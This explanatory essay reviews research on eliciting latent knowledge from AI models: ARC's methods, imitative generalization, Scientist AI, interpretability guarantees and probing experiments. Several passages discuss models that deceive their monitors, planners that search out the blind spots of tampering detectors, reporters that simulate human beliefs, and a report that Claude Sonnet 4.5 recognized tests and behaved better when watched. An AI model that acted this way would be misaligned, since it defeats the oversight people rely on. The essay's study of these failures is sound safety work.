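The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since developed methods that compete with sampling on several related problems, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. But there is nothing to explain in a random network, and in ARC's framework its explanation can be empty. The methods' success is therefore good evidence for the estimating half of the plan, but very little evidence about whether a program can find an explanation of something a network has learned. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use.

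Even tiny trained networks are still too hard to explain formally. ARC has published a set of them called AlgZoo, including one with 432 parameters that has learned to find the second-largest number in a list. Large language models have billions of times as many parameters. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC says that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter claims to have done so, and to have calculated from the weights that the 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, but the code is private, so outsiders can't check this.

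Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding a network's explanation is not much harder than training it, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He says ARC has done little recent work on defining goals in terms of the causes of observations, which was the point of the vault example, because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

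### What a microscope user would get

Even complete success would give people much less than microscope AI promises. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. ARC replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, and should help find positions where the program's assumptions fail. It would not teach a person the rules of chess. Someone could extract the rules only by asking a precise question whose answer was those rules. If a program stopped trying to win, the system would lower its estimate of the program's chances without ever reporting that the program had stopped trying.

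So its users must already know what to ask. This suits the owner of the vault, who has a clear question and needs a trustworthy answer, but not a biologist who hopes to learn something new from a model of disease.

In the miasma example with the party guests, if a predictor's trusted data contain only ordinary flu, mechanistic anomaly detection could flag a party where someone had poisoned the guests. People would then know which outbreak to investigate, but they would have to investigate it themselves. The flag might also be a false alarm, set off by a harmless outbreak that spread in a new way.

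The explanation itself might represent the hidden cause of the observations. In the Game of Life, a program that explains why the two sensors are correlated has to represent the glider somehow, and a good explanation of the outbreaks might have to represent the virus. The explanation might also be easier to study than the original network, because it picks out the structure that links one observation to another. ARC doesn't count on this, and it expects explanations of large models to be about as big as the models. Finding the virus in an explanation would also require interpreting it, with the same risk of seeing something that isn't there.

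## Training a predictor whose knowledge people can already use

A biologist would still have to extract information about the virus from a formal explanation that nobody can read. Developers might avoid this step by training the predictor so that whatever it learns is already in a form people can use. Imitative generalization, which ARC considered as a way to get better training labels, would put the knowledge into notes that people consult when they make predictions. A later proposal called Scientist AI would put it into ordinary sentences, each with a probability.

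### Searching for notes instead of weights

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version of a mechanism that Christiano had proposed. Its example is a set of labelled dog photographs, $D$, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. Someone wants labels for a second set, $D'$, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on $D$ may learn that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits $D$ perfectly but fails on $D'$. A person who had never heard of huskies would still find the rule silly, because they would expect "husky" to refer to a kind of dog.

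Imitative generalization tries to make use of that expectation. It searches for a body of notes, $z$, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of candidate notes and choose the more plausible one. A model learns to imitate these judgments.
2. People label photos from $D$ with some candidate notes in hand. A second model learns to imitate them.
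3. A program uses both models to search for the best notes, $z^{*}$.
4. People use $z^{*}$ to label a sample of $D'$. A third model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The best notes are those that maximize

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is the probability a person gives to the notes $z$ before seeing any data, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability a person who has read the notes gives to label $y$ for photo $x$. On $D$, the note about snow and the note about wolves predict the labels equally well, so the choice between them depends on $P_H(z)$. People extrapolate from snow to grass when they apply the notes, so no model has to. If everything works, the result is roughly what a person would conclude after studying all of $D$.

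A reader suggested instead training a model to explain each of its predictions and penalizing explanations that sound fishy. Barnes replied that nothing would tie those explanations to the reasoning the model actually used. Under imitative generalization, by contrast, notes that merely sound good get a low score because people who rely on them predict badly.

### When the best notes are a network

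Barnes doesn't think text alone will be enough. Explaining in words how to recognize a breed is probably much harder than showing someone a few examples, and writing down everything a vision model has learned about images would take an extremely long text. For a subject like protein folding, it's unclear how people would understand the instructions at all.

So the notes might instead be a neural network with written annotations, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. With text alone, the person would have to work through the image pixel by pixel, but annotated detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats would let them run the network and reason from what it detects, without knowing how the detectors work.

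But the annotations have to be right, and one that calls the snow detector a husky detector fits $D$ just as well as the correct one. Barnes hopes that people would reject the wrong one as implausible on seeing that the "husky" signal could fire without any contribution from ears, tail or coat. That judgment is easy because people know what dogs look like, but it's much harder for a neuron in the vault's predictor that might track either the diamond or the owner's belief about it.

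Judging the notes is also harder than using them. A person can label one photo using only the few pages about similar dogs, but has to assess all the notes together to say how plausible they are, because claims that are each plausible may conflict.

Barnes sees a moderate convergence between imitative generalization and microscope AI. Microscope AI extracts an understandable version of the knowledge from a finished network, while imitative generalization searches among understandable versions from the start. Both approaches depend on whether such a version exists and how to write it down. If the best notes turn out to be a copy of an ordinary network's weights, people will need interpretability tools to understand them.

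Christiano and colleagues assume that the practical problems can be solved, and argue that ontology mismatch would still leave ELK unsolved. If the notes that best predict the vault's footage are a long program, with instructions to run it on the first part of the video and copy out the pixels it produces, they wouldn't help anyone find the diamond.

Such notes should lose points for plausibility, but better predictions can outweigh that. Suppose the opaque notes lead people to give the right answer a probability of 90% in each of 1,000 cases, while the best readable notes lead them to give it 80%. The data then favor the opaque notes by a factor of

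$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{51}$$

The search would select the opaque notes even if people judged them a billion times less plausible. One could give plausibility more weight, but the search would then select notes that predict less well.

This problem is part of what led Christiano to ELK. He had hoped people could learn what a dangerous agent knows instead of training the agent. But people who had adopted the agent's model of the world might still not be able to tell whether an action it proposed was dangerous.

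Christiano and colleagues still describe a way to combine this idea with the penalties on bad reporters. A strong penalty might force even a bad reporter to translate the predictor's state most of the time and to use misleading shortcuts only where they save effort. During training, people could then do the reporter's job themselves, using learned notes that list the translation and the shortcuts separately. To get true answers, they would leave out the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to force this pattern. The notes would still have to be in a form people could use, which might be less efficient than letting a network learn the same tricks directly.

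### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes its principle as separating understanding of the world from any preference about how it turns out. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a sentence and returns the probability that it is true.

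In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start by rewriting the training data. Direct measurements, outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that somebody made. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, without presenting the claim itself as fact.

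The truth of the claim itself becomes a latent variable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes latent variables as hypotheses about the world that nobody has directly observed but that help to explain the data. If a guard writes in the log that the diamond was on the pedestal at nine o'clock, the system must consider that the diamond was there as one possible explanation for the entry. Another might be that the guard took a bribe. People can then ask about the diamond itself as well as about what a guard would write. The first question calls for a direct translator and the second for a simulator, so the design gives each question its own wording.

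The predictor can answer a question directly, or it can reason through latent statements that a second model, the Explainer, proposes. Suppose the question is whether the stone will pass the buyer's hardness test, and the Explainer proposes the statement "someone has swapped the stone". The predictor gives this a probability of 30%. It gives the stone a 5% chance of passing if someone has swapped it and a 95% chance if nobody has. Together these imply

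$$0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.95 = 68\%$$

If the predictor's direct answer is 90%, the two answers conflict, and training penalizes the conflict. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would break this kind of consistency. In this respect, the Explainer differs from an activation reader, which learns to describe another model's activations after the fact. Ordinary language models aren't reliably consistent in this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work which found that their probability judgments violate even simple rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one.

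But consistent answers can be false. Suppose "someone has swapped the stone" has come to mean, to the predictor, "people would conclude that someone has swapped the stone". After a swap that people couldn't detect, the predictor would give the statement a low probability, and all its other answers could be consistent with that.

Bengio and colleagues reply that everything a latent statement helps to explain constrains its meaning, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the claims of many different people. A statement with a hidden second meaning would fit this evidence less well and take longer to describe. This is a good argument when people later discover their mistakes. The data contain many frauds that fooled everyone until somebody ran a test, and a predictor that confused truth with belief would explain them badly. The argument is much weaker for a swap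 that nobody will ever discover, because "the diamond is there" and "nobody will ever find it missing" fit all the data equally well. Which one is simpler depends on the predictor's concepts, and ARC showed in its counterexample to complexity penalties that the truthful translation can be the longer one.

Bengio seems to share some of this concern. When asked at the end of a talk, published as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said that the meanings of latent variables might drift. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings match what a normal language model would say. That would catch gross errors, but a model trained on human writing may answer as a person would, so its agreement proves little about an undetectable theft.

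### What Bengio and colleagues say about ELK

Bengio and colleagues claim only to partially mitigate ELK. They acknowledge that the predictor's network may contain beliefs that no statement can express, and that it may infer facts that its answers never reveal.

In his talk, Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The predictor may answer "unknown" even when it knows more, but people can trust a confident "true" or "false", at least as data and computing power grow without limit. People should take an action only if the predictor can confidently say that it is safe. Because it is rarely certain whether an action will cause harm, people would ask a question that has a definite answer, which is whether the probability of harm, given all the data, lies in a particular range.

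The 2026 paper makes this precise. Let $P_n$ be the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to a statement after seeing the data. With a tolerance of 10%, the predictor fails if, for example, it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when $P_n$ is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the result follows almost immediately from the proof's assumption that the predictor's answers converge to $P_n$ on the questions people will ask. ELK is largely the problem of finding a training method that satisfies this assumption on questions nobody can check. The paper requires a training objective that only $P_n$ minimizes, but it doesn't prove that any particular procedure will find the intended meanings.

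Rare failures of the assumption may also matter more than they seem to. The vault's AI searches through many plans, and if it keeps those that the predictor rates as safe with high confidence, it will tend to find the rare plans for which the assumption fails. The assumption therefore has to hold for the plans that the search selects.

The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those likely to cause serious harm even when a safety check screens their answers:

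$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss, before training favors some over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share. To use invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small but doesn't measure them for a real system.

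Bengio illustrates the argument with Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$. A predictor would similarly need to make many coordinated errors to steer people toward disaster, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

This argument is reasonable against a predictor that happens to have a hidden plan. It's less convincing against a human simulator, whose errors all come from misreading a word like "safe". That one misreading can produce thousands of mutually consistent errors. If training favors the misreading because it's simpler, $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large.

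*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent if its feedback depends only on the agent's behavior, even if that feedback is perfect. (Ward also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper.) The theorem doesn't directly refute the Scientist AI paper, which proposes a predictor that learns from a fixed data set instead of feedback on its behavior, and claims only that dangerous predictors are improbable. But it's a reason to doubt that rewarding good answers can determine what the answers mean.

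### What a human form costs

Bengio and colleagues argue that their design need not lose any of a language model's predictive ability. For any unfinished text, one can ask how likely the statement is that a certain word comes next. Rewriting the data also adds information about sources and removes nothing. They call preserving this ability an engineering requirement and say they haven't verified it empirically.

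Even if the argument is right, it shows only that statements can express every prediction. The reasons for a prediction may not fit into statements. A predictor that answers directly can use everything its network has learned, including what it can't put into words. It loses little predictive power this way, but people still have to solve ELK for the knowledge it leaves unstated. If people accept only answers that follow from stated reasons, the answers can't draw on that knowledge.

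Requiring a predictor's knowledge to be in a form people can use probably reduces its accuracy more in some subjects than in others. Language can describe things that nobody has named. Overseers who believe in miasma could understand the statement "something too small to see multiplies in sick people and passes to others", and a biologist could test it. Here, the requirement might reduce accuracy very little. For protein folding or vision, much of what makes a network accurate may have no short description, and requiring one could lose most of the advantage of training the network.

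Someone using microscope AI might accept weaker predictions in return for knowledge they can use. Christiano and colleagues can accept less of a drop in performance, because if the opaque predictor performed much better, somebody would have a reason to deploy it anyway.

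## The case that average-case guarantees are enough

Microscope users may be able to accept a weaker guarantee as well as weaker predictions. ARC aims its counterexamples at a full solution to ELK, but people who only want to learn from a model could drop some of the requirements of a full solution.

| Demand | Why ARC makes it | When a microscope user might drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The method works for every possible predictor | Nobody knows how future predictors will represent what they know | They study one finished network and only need to be right about that one |
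| It answers every question that has a clear answer | The footage could mislead the owner in many different ways | They can ask only the questions that the method handles well |
| It costs little more than the predictor itself | Otherwise developers may deploy the predictor without it | They can spend years on one network |
| It withstands a planner that searches for plans the reporter approves | The vault's AI chooses its plans this way | They use the model only to learn, so no planner is searching for its blind spots |

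Dropping the limit on resources also means accepting the risk that somebody else deploys a more dangerous system while the microscope users are still studying their network.

### Four weaker guarantees

Let $r(P, x, q)$ be the answer that some method gives to question $q$ about case $x$, using predictor $P$. The method could be a trained reporter, a probe or manual analysis. An answer is bad if the predictor's latent knowledge clearly includes a better one. A full solution to ELK gives no bad answers for any $P$, $x$ or $q$, but people could accept a weaker guarantee.

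Researchers could require good answers only for the networks that developers train. The breaker would then have to show that ordinary training produces the predictor in a counterexample, not just that such a predictor could exist. This would allow methods that rely on some regularity in trained networks. But nobody can list all the networks that training will produce, so researchers can only test the ones they have and hope that later ones are similar.

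They could also accept a measured error rate:

$$\Pr_{(P,x,q)\sim D}\big[\,r(P,x,q)\ \text{is bad}\,\big] \le \delta$$

Here $D$ is a stated distribution of networks, cases and questions, and $\delta$ is the error rate people will tolerate. If a method makes no mistakes in $n$ random tests from $D$, people can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. It takes about 300 tests without a mistake to support an upper bound of 1%, and about 3 million to support one of one in a million. The tests provide no such assurance about cases outside $D$.

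Another option is to rely on the method for only some facts. ARC already does this to some extent by restricting itself to narrow elicitation. In a talk on ELK, Christiano argued that eliciting knowledge would solve much of the problem of deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only when it was clear what the model knew and how to describe it. A microscope user could restrict the guarantee much further, to a single fact in a single network.

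Finally, people could tolerate mistakes that they would notice. The guarantee would then limit only the probability of a bad answer without warning. The warning might be a failed experiment or a disagreement between two reporters. The method could also return "unknown" instead of an answer, as Bengio's predictor can. This weaker guarantee suits a biologist, who can test answers in a laboratory, better than the owner of the vault.

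People can combine average-case guarantees. A particular user may need only a probe that is right 99% of the time about one fact in one network, even though such a probe falls far short of solving ELK.

### Hubinger's levels

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) describes eight levels of progress in interpretability, roughly in order of difficulty. He uses "worst-case" differently from ARC, whose worst case covers all possible networks. For Hubinger, best-case transparency means understanding some part of a network well, and worst-case transparency means being able to answer questions about the whole of a single network, such as whether it represents a certain fact anywhere.

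At level 1, researchers understand most of the main parts of a finished network. They can be right about some facts, but they can't conclude that the network doesn't know something, because the knowledge might be in a part they don't understand. At level 2, they also understand how the parts developed during training. Level 3 requires tools that stay accurate even when developers train a network to score well on them.

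Level 4 extends level 1 to questions about the whole network. Hubinger thinks it could solve ELK, since researchers could reliably determine whether a network knows a given fact. But his standard is lower than ARC's, because the tools only have to work on networks that normal training produces. Developers could choose an architecture that is easier to interpret, as long as it stayed competitive. Levels 5 and 6 extend levels 2 and 3 in the same way.

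Levels 4 to 6 assume that the network isn't deceptive, meaning that it isn't playing along with its training while trying to evade the tools. Levels 7 and 8 drop this assumption, and Hubinger expects them to be extremely difficult. A deceptive network could follow a strategy as simple as behaving well until something very strange happens.

Anyone who stops at level 4 can't tell whether a network is deceptive, so they can't tell whether their guarantee applies to it. Level 6 might solve this, because developers could train away something they think deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This works only if deception does require it. A predictor trained only on data may have less reason to deceive than an agent has, but people would still need evidence that it isn't deceptive.

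### How a search multiplies errors

A small error rate is much less reassuring when a planner searches for plans that pass. Suppose the vault's AI considers 1,000,000 plans, of which 100 protect the diamond, 10,000 tamper with the camera so that the diamond looks safe, and the rest visibly fail. A reporter then checks the plans that look good. It approves every plan that protects the diamond and catches 99% of the tampering.

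| Type of plan | Considered | Looks good on camera | Approved by the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the diamond | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tampers with the camera | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Visibly fails | 989,900 | 0 | 0 |

Plans with undetected tampering make up only 0.01% of all plans but half of the approved ones, so an owner who picks an approved plan at random has a 50% chance of losing the diamond. The reporter still helps a lot, since 99% of the plans that look good on camera are bad.

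More generally, if $S$ plans succeed, $T$ plans tamper, and the reporter misses a share $m$ of the tampering, then

$$\text{bad share of approved plans} = \frac{mT}{mT + S}$$

Reducing this share to 1% would require a reporter that misses only about one tampering plan in 10,000. The result also depends on how hard the real task is. If the thieves became so skilled that only one plan in the million could stop them, the same reporter would approve 100 tampering plans and one good one.

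This calculation assumes that the planner doesn't adapt to the reporter. A planner that learns which plans the reporter approves can search for more plans with tampering that the reporter misses. The miss rate may then rise well above the 1% measured beforehand.

A biologist studying a fixed model of cells might write down 1,000 questions before seeing any answers. If the method gives wrong answers to about 1% of questions like these, she should expect about 10 wrong answers. No planner has searched for questions on which the method fails, so the error rate in use should be close to the rate in testing.

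Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar difference when they discuss manipulation that people can't recognize. They argue that such manipulation is rare by default because it happens only when somebody selects actions very carefully. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a 10-second advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. An AI could predict what the viewer would have come to value after other advertisements that had seemed equally acceptable to them. If almost none of those led to paperclips, the viewer has reason to distrust the one that did, even without understanding how it worked.

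This argument relies on the average case, although the project aims at the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues call it only their current best guess. It requires predictions about many things that didn't happen, which a solution to ELK might not provide. The average can also be misleading. If most changes to the atmosphere slowly drove people mad, normal air would look like the exception, so the argument also requires a reason to favor the conditions people are adapted to.

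### People select too

A low average error rate protects the biologist only if she treats all the answers alike, but people tend to follow up the ideas that interest them. Suppose a microscope AI produces 10,000 claims about cells, of which 100 are wrong. Perhaps 20 of the correct claims and 50 of the wrong ones would surprise an expert, since false claims are more likely to conflict with what experts already know. If the biologist follows up only those 70 surprising claims, 71% of them will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how a method with a 1% error rate could mislead someone looking for discoveries.

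Her position is still better than the vault owner's, because nobody designed the wrong claims to fool her and experiments may expose many of them. The danger grows with selection pressure, for instance if a program ranks millions of interpretations by how convincing she finds them. So using the model only to learn isn't enough. The measured error rate holds best for questions people choose before seeing the answers.

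### The pragmatic view of interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach, including interpretability, will make people highly confident that an AI far more capable than humans is safe. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

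He thinks people have held tests of behavior to a stricter standard than interpretability. They reject such tests because a deceptive model could pass them, but interpretability also has serious flaws. Its best tools leave errors, and it's very hard to prove that a network contains no deception. Even someone who understood 99% of a network might worry about the rest.

One commenter replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This would turn partial understanding into a much stronger guarantee, provided the understood part was still useful. Another commenter answered that existing explanations cover more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain. Explanations may also include behavior that nobody has understood, for example through the exact strengths of the features they use.

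Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. He had previously thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now thought it had a high chance of being a medium one. For example, researchers may find a noisy version of the direction in a network that represents refusing a request. This is good enough to predict whether the model will refuse, but not for work that needs great precision.

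Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarizes the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If the gaps are random, the chance of picking up a given concept at a given moment is about 81%. That would give a biologist a great deal to study, though it would make a poor alarm for the vault.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. One of its main examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They understood very little about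 how the model worked overall, but they knew enough to discover that the 0% was wrong. The subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests, so the 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how the model would behave if it thought nobody was testing it.

The team now measures progress by "proxy tasks", tests that stand in for a larger goal. In one, researchers look for a secret goal that others have trained into a model. Such tasks suit an average-case guarantee because people can count successes and compare methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that pursuing scores on them will displace understanding. This objection matters less for a safeguard, which only has to work, than for microscope AI, whose purpose is to help people understand what the model knows.

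Nanda also limits his claims by focusing mainly on early powerful systems, which he expects to be much easier to evaluate and control than later ones. Christiano and colleagues spoke to people who similarly hoped that weaker AI systems could help humanity reach a more stable position before ELK becomes a serious problem. But they had met nobody willing to leave the problem unsolved forever. In their example, people would have to trust an AI-run factory without knowing whether it was making drones to kill them.

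They also think worst-case research could help people who want a weaker guarantee. Researchers who know of a counterexample know which failures to look for in experiments, and new training methods will be ready if the existing ones start to fail.

### Errors that tests can't measure

To measure an error rate, people need cases where they know the right answer. A human simulator can get all of these right. Suppose one vault in 100 contains tampering that people can't detect, and the simulator is wrong about all of those vaults and right about the rest. If people test it on 3,000 vaults they can check, they will find no mistakes and conclude that its error rate is below 0.1%. Its true error rate is 1%, and all the errors are on the vaults where the owner most needs a correct answer.

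The conclusion would be correct for vaults that people can check. Extending it to other vaults requires a reason to think the method works the same way there. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that only recognizes thoughts like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. Plausible reasons can also be wrong. The team expected probes built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't.

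Researchers can partly get around this by planting the answer, as in the auditing game and the tests with secret goals. These tests are closer to ELK than an ordinary benchmark is, because the investigators can't find the answer just by copying their own earlier judgments. But a planted goal may look different inside a network from one that arose in ordinary training. Google DeepMind warns that such artificial models can have quirks that don't carry over to real ones.

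With a real model, people may not agree on what counts as a correct answer. Nanda said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a model that says something false might be lying, honestly mistaken or blindly following a rule of thumb. A method for detecting lies can't have a meaningful error rate until people can tell these apart in at least some cases.

### Many reporters with different errors

If one reporter isn't reliable enough, people can combine several. Christiano and colleagues' fallback strategy does this by rejecting a plan if any reporter's answer mentions tampering.

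In the example with a million plans, one reporter missed 1% of the tampering and approved 100 bad plans. If a second reporter had the same miss rate but its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about one bad plan would get past both, and about 99% of the approved plans would protect the diamond. But if the second reporter missed half of the bad plans that the first one missed, 50 would get past both, and a third of the approved plans would be bad.

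The benefit therefore depends on whether the reporters make different mistakes. Besides varying the penalties, Christiano and colleagues suggest some ways to encourage this:

- Use labels from people who might make different mistakes, including a small set of extremely careful labels.
- Include cases designed to be hard for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what happened.
- Train some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it can't be sure what the human evaluators are capable of.

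Rejecting a plan if any reporter raises an alarm also makes it safer to experiment with new penalties. A new penalty might accidentally produce a human simulator, but that reporter can't cancel another reporter's alarm. But this rule also causes more false alarms. If each of 20 reporters independently rejected 5% of the good plans, only about 36% of the good plans would pass all 20.

Even very different training methods may leave the reporters with the same blind spots. If the labelers have never heard of a certain kind of tampering, none of their labels will show it, and a hundred human simulators would be no better at catching it than one. A planner that searches for plans which pass every reporter will also tend to find their shared blind spots. So people can't simply multiply the miss rates they measured separately.

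The best reason to include interpretability in a portfolio, even if it's no more accurate than other methods, is Nanda's hope that it will make different mistakes from tests of behavior. A commenter on his article suggests that it might, because companies put a lot of effort into making a model's answers sound friendly, so the answers may reveal less about the model than its internals do. That advantage would shrink if developers also trained models against readings of their internals.

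## Do models hold facts in a simply readable form?

A probe can catch errors that a model's answers don't reveal only if the model's activations contain the facts in a form the probe can detect. ARC's worst case would also matter much less if the facts people want were simple functions of the activations, such as weighted sums.

Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, using statements that are clearly true or false. A simple probe may work well when trained on correct labels, but people may be unable to find that probe without labels for the cases they care about. The experiments give quite different answers on these two points.

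### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on people's labels can learn people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels. They relied instead on the fact that, whatever people believe, a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

Their method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations. To remove the obvious difference between the two endings, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and do the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts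 the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

$$\big[\,p^+ - (1 - p^-)\,\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make it zero without learning anything, so the other term increases as the smaller probability moves away from zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

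The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". When scoring each probe, Burns and colleagues picked whichever end gave the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to decide without labels.

On ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias toward one label, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. (A sixth model had already trained on most of the test datasets, so the averages leave it out.)

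In one test that was closer to ELK, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make the model answer wrongly too. This didn't work on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations stayed above 82%. At least in this case, the activations still contained correct answers that the model had stopped giving.

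### What else satisfies the loss

CCS was supposed to work because few features besides truth would behave so consistently. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h$$

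The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The feature could be whether the question mentions a banana.

The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. So they also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler methods that use no labels fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished the two added words perfectly.

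In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a model tuned to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, then presented a text about a new company without her answer. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give, although the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

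These probes look like human simulators in a real network. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in her opinion. Under either explanation, the probe isn't tracking the review's own sentiment.

Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer in a simple form. The methods without labels failed because another feature was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that these methods assume knowledge will be the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

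Burns argued that only a few features behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model can predict internet text better if it tracks what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Adding more consistency rules may not help much, because a person's beliefs can satisfy those too.

### Models that err on cue

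If people need labels after all, it matters whether a probe trained on cases they can label still works on cases they can't. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). Each one answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

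In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On the hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one that read the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's prompts, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

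| Probe, tested on Bob's hard questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Labels, both versions of each question | 75% |
| Labels, question only | 68% |
| CCS on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS on all questions, including Bob's | 15% |

The last row is a serious problem for CCS, whose main attraction is that it can train on questions nobody can label. Here, training on those questions made it much worse. CCS was also very sensitive to prompt wording. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording for one model, CCS's share fell from 67% to about zero, while the best labelled method's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

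The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training questions as the best probe, which they could do without labels for Bob's prompts.

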